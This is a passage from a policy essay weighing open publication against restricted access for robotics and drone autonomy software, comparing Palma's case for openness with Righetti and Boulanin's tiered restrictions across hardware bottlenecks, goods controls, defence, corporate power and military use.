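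The government at first imposed the same controls on every agent on the list, which its own advisers said made legitimate work on the less dangerous ones difficult. It later put 13 in a top tier. The tier-specific requirements that Morse lists, such as extra barriers and continuing checks on staff, added to the controls on those 13 without easing any on the rest. Righetti and Boulanin's tiers would do more to ease the burden on less dangerous work, provided authors could quickly find out which tier their work was in. A committee could help by publishing worked examples, answering questions within a few days, and correcting a first honest mistake rather than punishing it.

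## The arguments for openness and for restriction

Restrictions can delay researchers, deprive them of partners and sometimes put whole subjects off limits, so people who want restrictions need to show that they would prevent harm. Steven Palma, whom the AI Week conference lists as tech lead for LeRobot, Hugging Face's open robotics project, doubts that they would. His June 2026 Hugging Face essay, *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe*, is the most direct defence of open robotics so far. He writes that people at almost every robotics event ask him whether accessible robots will help those with bad intentions.

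Righetti and Boulanin still make the fullest case for restriction. Palma doesn't mention them in his essay, but he disagrees with them on several points.

### Where the two sides agree

Palma accepts that export controls, dual-use research policies and weapons treaties apply to robotics as they do to other fields, but he objects to secrecy as the default. Righetti and Boulanin also reject general closure and would leave low-risk work unrestricted. The dispute is about a small class of material, such as a finished swarming package.

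Some of Palma's arguments don't address his opponents' position, because he attacks "extreme secrecy", which they don't propose. He doesn't discuss whether he would accept restricting access to a single unusually dangerous repository, although his general reasoning suggests that he wouldn't.

Both sides have backers with an interest in the outcome. Palma's employer hosts open models and sells robots. The Council of the European Union partly funded Righetti and Boulanin's article through a decision on promoting responsible AI for peace and security.

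Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that people who disagree about openness in AI differ mostly in their beliefs, and less often in their basic values. The beliefs concern how large the risks are, whether restriction works, and how soon more dangerous systems will arrive. Evidence can in principle change such beliefs. Much of the dispute in robotics also seems to be about beliefs rather than values, but military use is a clear exception.

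### Whether hardware limits attackers

According to Palma, people can download software in seconds, but building a robot also takes actuators (the motors that move its joints), batteries, factories and industrial expertise, which can't be downloaded. LeRobot gives people datasets and learning tools, but it doesn't make these other requirements easier to meet. On this view, restricting code does little to change what an attacker can build.

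For humanoid robots he is largely right, at least for now. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* (2026) announced an open robot with about $2,500 of parts, many of them 3D-printed. The release includes assembly instructions, control software and training environments. But the robot is "just a pair of legs", as *Hugging Face Launches $2,500 DIY Humanoid Robot* points out, and a capable humanoid often still costs more than a car. The developers call their robot experimental and show it using an early program for standing, so an attacker would have little use for it.

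The same project may also undermine the argument. Its developers complain that expensive, closed machines create "a bottleneck for open robot learning", and they want to remove it. Palma's Hugging Face profile lists the announcement among his published articles, so he is relying on a barrier that his own project is meant to lower. If the project succeeds, he will need a different reason to think that open humanoid software is safe.

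The hardware argument already mostly fails for cheap drones. Lorenz Meier created PX4, an open autopilot comparable to ArduPilot, and founded Auterion, which sells drone software. In July 2026 he argued that armies now buy attack drones much as consumers buy phones, replacing the hardware every two or three years while the lasting value moves into software. DroneXL (2026) found that the three government programmes he cited largely supported him, but that Auterion had a commercial stake in each, which he hadn't mentioned. In one programme, the Pentagon ordered 30,000 one-way attack drones for roughly $150 million, or about $5,000 each. Hobbyists can buy flight modules that run PX4 from €100, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss-designed software steers kamikaze drones*.

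If airframes are easy to get and good software is scarce, restricting software would affect what attackers lack. A software seller has a commercial reason to think software is the valuable part, but Paterson and Khalil (2026), two security researchers who have no drone company to promote, reach a similar view in *The ungoverned sky*, a brief for Australia's Lowy Institute that the Australian Federal Police funded. They describe 3D printing as an easy way for extremists to modify drones, but say autonomous navigation takes advanced coding, testing facilities and specialist knowledge.

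This supports restricting a finished navigation package more than restricting basic flight control, which has been public for years. Like Swift's code, the package would matter most to people who could use it but couldn't write it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) calls this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

The need for explosives is also a physical bottleneck, which Palma doesn't mention. In November 2025, police in Queensland arrested seven people who had 20 kilograms of explosive material and an explosive device mounted on a drone. A year earlier, American authorities stopped a man who planned to fly explosives into a power station in Nashville. Paterson and Khalil's account of these plots mentions no open robotics code. The plotters probably found it harder to get explosives unnoticed than to get the drone to fly. But some uses of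 drones need no explosives. The man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 had scouted them with a drone.

Nearly all of this disagreement is about facts. A register of misuse could settle much of it by recording what each attacker bought, downloaded, wrote and failed to obtain. Someone would then still have to make a value judgement about how many researchers it is worth inconveniencing to stop a few moderately skilled attackers.

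### Whether to control goods or information

Both sides cite gene synthesis but draw opposite lessons from it. Righetti and Boulanin want repositories to copy the identity checks that DNA companies make. Palma thinks publication should stay unrestricted, since biosecurity researchers found that controls are most effective at the physical step of making DNA.

His source is a *Science* editorial, *Protein design meets biosecurity* (Baker and Church, 2024), which proposes that each synthesis machine check every new sequence and that all sequences be recorded, encrypted where necessary. Investigators could search the records only in an emergency, to trace a dangerous agent back to whoever ordered it. Baker, a protein designer, and Church, a geneticist, share Palma's dislike of secrecy and want funders and publishers to discourage scientists from using biosecurity as an excuse not to share methods.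 But they don't compare synthesis controls with limits on publication, so the editorial can't show which works better.

Biologists have also begun to restrict some information. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a system that gives people different levels of access to a study's sensitive data and software. *Science* accepted the arrangement, which Microsoft believes was a first for a leading journal. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello, proposes a similar system for biological AI tools, with access depending on each tool's risk. The example of biology therefore supports both Palma's view that the physical step is a good place for controls and Righetti and Boulanin's view that a field can restrict a little of its information without closing the rest.

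Palma's general rule is that safety policy should target a technology's physical chokepoints, when it has them. Drones may not have one. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, argues that states have largely failed to restrict drones because there is no clear point at which to intervene. The parts are ordinary consumer goods, and drones have legitimate civilian and military uses. The Nvidia modules in Russian weapons are consistent with this argument. Choussat is far more frightened of drones than Palma is, but if Choussat is right about supply, Palma's preferred alternative to restricting code is weak too.

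Paterson and Khalil are more hopeful about controls on goods. They want governments to ban the sale of drones that lack working geofences and remote identification, which broadcasts the drone's identity and position. Officials would check compliance themselves instead of trusting manufacturers. Such trust has already proved risky. DJI, which has about 70 percent of the consumer market, announced in November 2025 that it would replace its hard geofences with warnings.

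Market rules don't cover people who build drones at home, and owners can disable the safety features on drones they bought. To deal with home-made parts, Paterson and Khalil propose restricting information too. An international database would list prohibited designs for 3D-printed drone components, and file-sharing sites and printer makers would block those designs. They want the list to stay narrow because most such parts have innocent uses. That will be difficult, since the same bracket may hold a camera or a grenade.

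Nobody seems to have measured whether controls on goods or on code would stop more attackers while imposing the same burden. Even with that measurement, people could reasonably disagree about who should bear it. Remote identification affects everyone who flies a drone, including children and wedding photographers, whereas restricting access to a navigation package affects a few hundred researchers. Someone who puts a very high value on free inquiry might still prefer remote identification.

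### Whether openness helps defenders

Palma argues that secrecy leaves defenders less informed, while people who mean harm keep sharing with each other. His best example is cryptography, where experts came to trust ciphers whose designers published them and invited attacks, and to distrust those that a company merely promised were unbreakable.

Shevlane and Dafoe worked out when this reasoning holds. A publication helps attackers if they wouldn't otherwise have the knowledge and can apply it. It helps defenders only if they also meet those two conditions, a good defence exists, and they can put it in place at a reasonable cost.

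Software flaws usually meet these extra conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. Physical systems are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up the master-key system, which meant changing locks by hand, building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing a flaw was normal.

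Openness can help fix flaws that can be patched. If a bug lets an intruder steer a hospital robot, open code lets outsiders find it, and the manufacturer can send out an update. Palma's cryptography example fits this case well. Openness carries some security risks even here. Righetti and Boulanin cite XZ Utils, a program distributed with Linux, into which unknown actors tried to insert a backdoor. Open development let the attackers pose as helpful contributors, but it also let an outside engineer find what they had done.

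A drone that flies explosives into an oil tank has no such flaw, because its software is doing what its user wants, so the defender has to protect the tank. Shevlane and Dafoe use drones as an example of an attack without a cheap, effective defence, because a drone can reach many points on a site by many different paths.

Defences have improved since they wrote that. Wouters (2026), in a policy brief for a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, lists interceptor drones that cost about $1,000 to $15,000 each. After the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, the Gulf states reported facing more than 2,300 drones and 300 missiles in 12 days, and said they had intercepted around 90 percent of them.

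That is a good result for air defence, but much worse than a software patch. If each drone independently has a 10 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Patches are also almost free to copy, whereas every refinery and stadium needs its own sensors, interceptors and trained staff. The Gulf figures come from national armies defending against large, long-range weapons, so they may be a poor guide to defending a crowd against a small drone. Paterson and Khalil note that radar can miss small drones, that each defensive system covers only a small area, and that authorities are reluctant to jam frequencies that phones and emergency services use.

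A better argument for openness than the analogy with patches is that an interceptor is itself a drone, so its builders can use much of the same flight software as an attacker. Biggs (2026), in *Auterion's CEO on drone warfare, interceptors, and the operating system for autonomy*, reports that Meier's company is now applying its software to drone defence. Nuclear research is different because, as Shevlane and Dafoe observe, a blueprint for a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. A method for hitting a small moving aircraft may even help the defender more than the attacker, whose target is often a stationary building.

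Under restricted access, defenders could still get such software if the gatekeepers recognised them as defenders. Established companies would probably get access, but a new workshop in Kharkiv with a good idea for a $1,000 interceptor might not, or might get it too late.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because if everyone relies on that excuse, the field will publish everything. Their argument seriously challenges using marginal risk to judge new results that several laboratories hold, but it is much weaker for code already on thousands of computers.

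They tentatively conclude that publication harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth. Two people could therefore agree on how much a swarming package would help attackers and defenders and still disagree about releasing it, because one of them cares more about those other benefits.

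### Whether secrecy concentrates power

Palma worries most about a future in which a few companies control the robots in homes, farms and hospitals, and nobody outside those companies understands how the robots work. If a company's central service failed or the company changed its terms, every robot that relied on the service could stop working. A closed household robot might also send floor plans and private conversations to a corporate database. Courts and regulators would have to rely on what the company told them.

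His chief executive, Clément Delangue, holds similar views. Heise's *A humanoid open source robot for 3000 US dollars* reports that Delangue wants people to be able to build and understand robots themselves, so that a few large companies don't dominate the field. In an interview with Turing Post, he also discussed how companies can use safety as cover for business interests. Hugging Face has its own business interest, having sold close to 10,000 of its open desktop robot, Reachy Mini.

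Dependence on a single company is a real danger. When the maker of BLHeli_32 shut down its server, drone owners could no longer get a safety fix. But the company kept that firmware closed for commercial reasons, long before anyone proposed moderating open robotics. Righetti and Boulanin's scheme would not change whether a hospital robot is open or closed, and restricting access to a swarming package would have almost no effect on who can inspect a vacuum cleaner.

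Palma's point applies more directly to who operates the restrictions. If companies alone decided what was too dangerous to share, they could use safety as a pretext, which Righetti and Boulanin also fear.

Open code doesn't guarantee that power stays dispersed. More than a decade ago Meier gave away PX4 and MAVLink, a widely used protocol for messages between drones and their controllers. Investors valued his company, Auterion, at over $600 million in 2025, and he now compares the position he wants in the drone industry to Microsoft's in computing. The comparison didn't reassure DroneXL's Haye Kesteloo, because Windows standardised computers and then "taxed" them for two decades. Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, owns part of Auterion, although Meier says that no hardware maker will own the winning platform. Anyone can copy PX4, but an army that has built thousands of drones around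 one company's version can't switch easily. Kesteloo would prefer governments to own an open interface that every supplier could use.

Nobody seems to have studied whether a narrow gate would strengthen large companies in robotics. That is a factual question, but how much the answer matters depends on a person's values. Someone who fears corporate control of ordinary life more than armed drones may oppose even a gate that works, while someone who lives near a front line may fear the drones more.

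### What past alarms can tell

Palma is sceptical of calls for secrecy partly because people have predicted so many technological disasters that never happened. He illustrates this with a timeline of technologies whose openness was expected to cause harm. He grants that some of the warnings were useful because they made people think about safety.

GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI at first withheld, is a natural example for the openness side. Whittlestone and Ovadya cite the researcher Zachary Lipton as suggesting that withholding it was either futile or a way to create hype. Shevlane and Dafoe report that two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show how easily a malicious actor could do the same. The students showed that withholding the model couldn't keep its abilities scarce for long, but OpenAI could still have been right to worry about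 mass-produced false text.

A list of failed predictions is also biased. It omits the warnings that came true, and it may include warnings about real dangers that people avoided by heeding them. A fair test would need a list of all the warnings, drawn up without knowing how they turned out.

Even a fair count of past alarms is little help in deciding whether to take a precaution without an estimate of the precaution's drawbacks. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one alarm in ten proves right and that a precaution would then prevent 50 units of harm. On average, the precaution prevents 0.1 × 50, or 5 units. It is worth taking if its drawbacks amount to 2 units, even though nine alarms in ten are false, but not if they amount to 10.

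One warning about robots has partly come true. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released *Slaughterbots*, a film in which swarms of tiny drones use facial recognition to kill political opponents. *Drones* (2024), a blog post revisiting the film, concluded that the war in Ukraine had not yet produced such weapons but had made precision strikes 10 to 100 times cheaper, which brought them within reach of armed groups and even individuals. Since then, a Russian drone that investigators believe chose its own target has killed civilians in Zaporizhzhia. No one has reported swarms like the ones in the film.

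The record on domestic terrorism is more favourable to Palma. American authorities arrested Rezwan Ferdaus in 2011 for plotting to fly explosive-laden drones into the Pentagon and the Capitol. Fifteen years later, Paterson and Khalil concede that domestic extremists' attempts to use drones as weapons have so far failed. They add that the number of violent plots involving drones has risen sharply in the past five years, and that past failure doesn't show what extremists will manage in future. The attempts may have failed because the police are good at catching plotters, or because such an attack is harder than it looks. Court records could help show which explanation is right.

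While the evidence is incomplete, people also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Palma starts from openness and wants restrictions to be justified, whereas the Centre for Future Generations, at least for advanced AI models, puts the burden on developers. Better data would leave fewer cases where this disagreement matters, but it can't settle which side should get the benefit of the doubt.

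### Military use in self-defence

PX4 began at ETH Zurich, a Swiss public university. Few people would judge all of its actual and potential users alike. Swissinfo reports that investigators have found PX4 in Ukrainian drones, that the Israeli army uses it, and that the United States has warned partners in the Middle East that the Islamic State could use it too.

ETH told Swiss television that it regretted the military use of the software but had no legal way to prevent it. It compared drone makers who adapt PX4 to phone makers who adapt Android. The Swiss government's economic affairs office said that remote-control tools could at first glance count as open source and so escape export controls. But it also said that software usable in war was on the list of goods whose export Switzerland banned after Russia invaded Ukraine.

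The people behind two leading open autopilots have taken opposite positions on weapons. ArduPilot's developers pledge not to help anyone turn it into a weapon. A photograph in *Ukraine's drone war ignites European production drive* (McElroy, 2026) shows Meier with President Zelensky and Germany's defence minister in February 2026, as Auterion signed a production deal with the Ukrainian drone maker Airlogix. According to DroneXL, the two companies' joint venture will mass-produce AI-guided strike drones for Ukraine. Developers on both sides gave their software away, so a commitment to openness doesn't determine whether they will help build weapons.

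Many people approve of open code in a Ukrainian drone but would be appalled to find the same code in an Islamic State one. Roboticists who wanted a rule on military use would have to choose whom to allow, and any choice would favour somebody.

| Rule | Ukraine's army | Russia's army | The Islamic State |
|---|---|---|---|
| No military use | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Use by state armies only | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
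| Use in lawful self-defence only | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No restriction on use | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A ban on all military use treats every army alike. A pacifist might support it for that reason, and so might someone who thinks cheap drones make wars longer and more frequent. But it also forbids an invaded country from using the software against its invader. If the invader has more factories and engineers, or ignores licences, the ban hurts the defender more.

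Limiting use to state armies would exclude the Islamic State, but also rebels whom many people support. Paterson and Khalil mention the Chin National Army in Myanmar, which fights the military government and has its own drone unit. They also describe how drones helped Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist armed group, overthrow Syria's president Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The group's leader then became president, so under this rule the same people would have become permitted users within weeks.

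A rule that allows only self-defence comes closest to international law, which lets a state defend itself against armed attack, but someone still has to decide who attacked whom. For Ukraine, the UN General Assembly did so clearly in March 2022, when 141 countries voted to deplore Russia's aggression and five voted against. In many other wars each side claims self-defence, and a committee of roboticists would have no special ability to judge between them.

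Amanda Brock of OpenUK, who would leave such judgements to lawmakers, told Hamill that any restrictions should apply to how people use code, and that suitable laws already exist in most cases. Her approach spares developers from picking a side. But it gives the Islamic State the same access to the code as Ukraine, at least until someone enforces a law against the group, and governments will judge their allies' wars more kindly than their rivals'. Declining to restrict military use is therefore also a political choice, even if many programmers think of it as staying out of politics.

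Facts matter less in this dispute than in the others. Both armies already have PX4, ArduPilot and engineers who can maintain private copies, so a new rule would probably ground few drones on either side. People who knew this could still disagree strongly about the rule, because it would also decide whether a Ukrainian engineer who arms drones can stay in the project that wrote the software.
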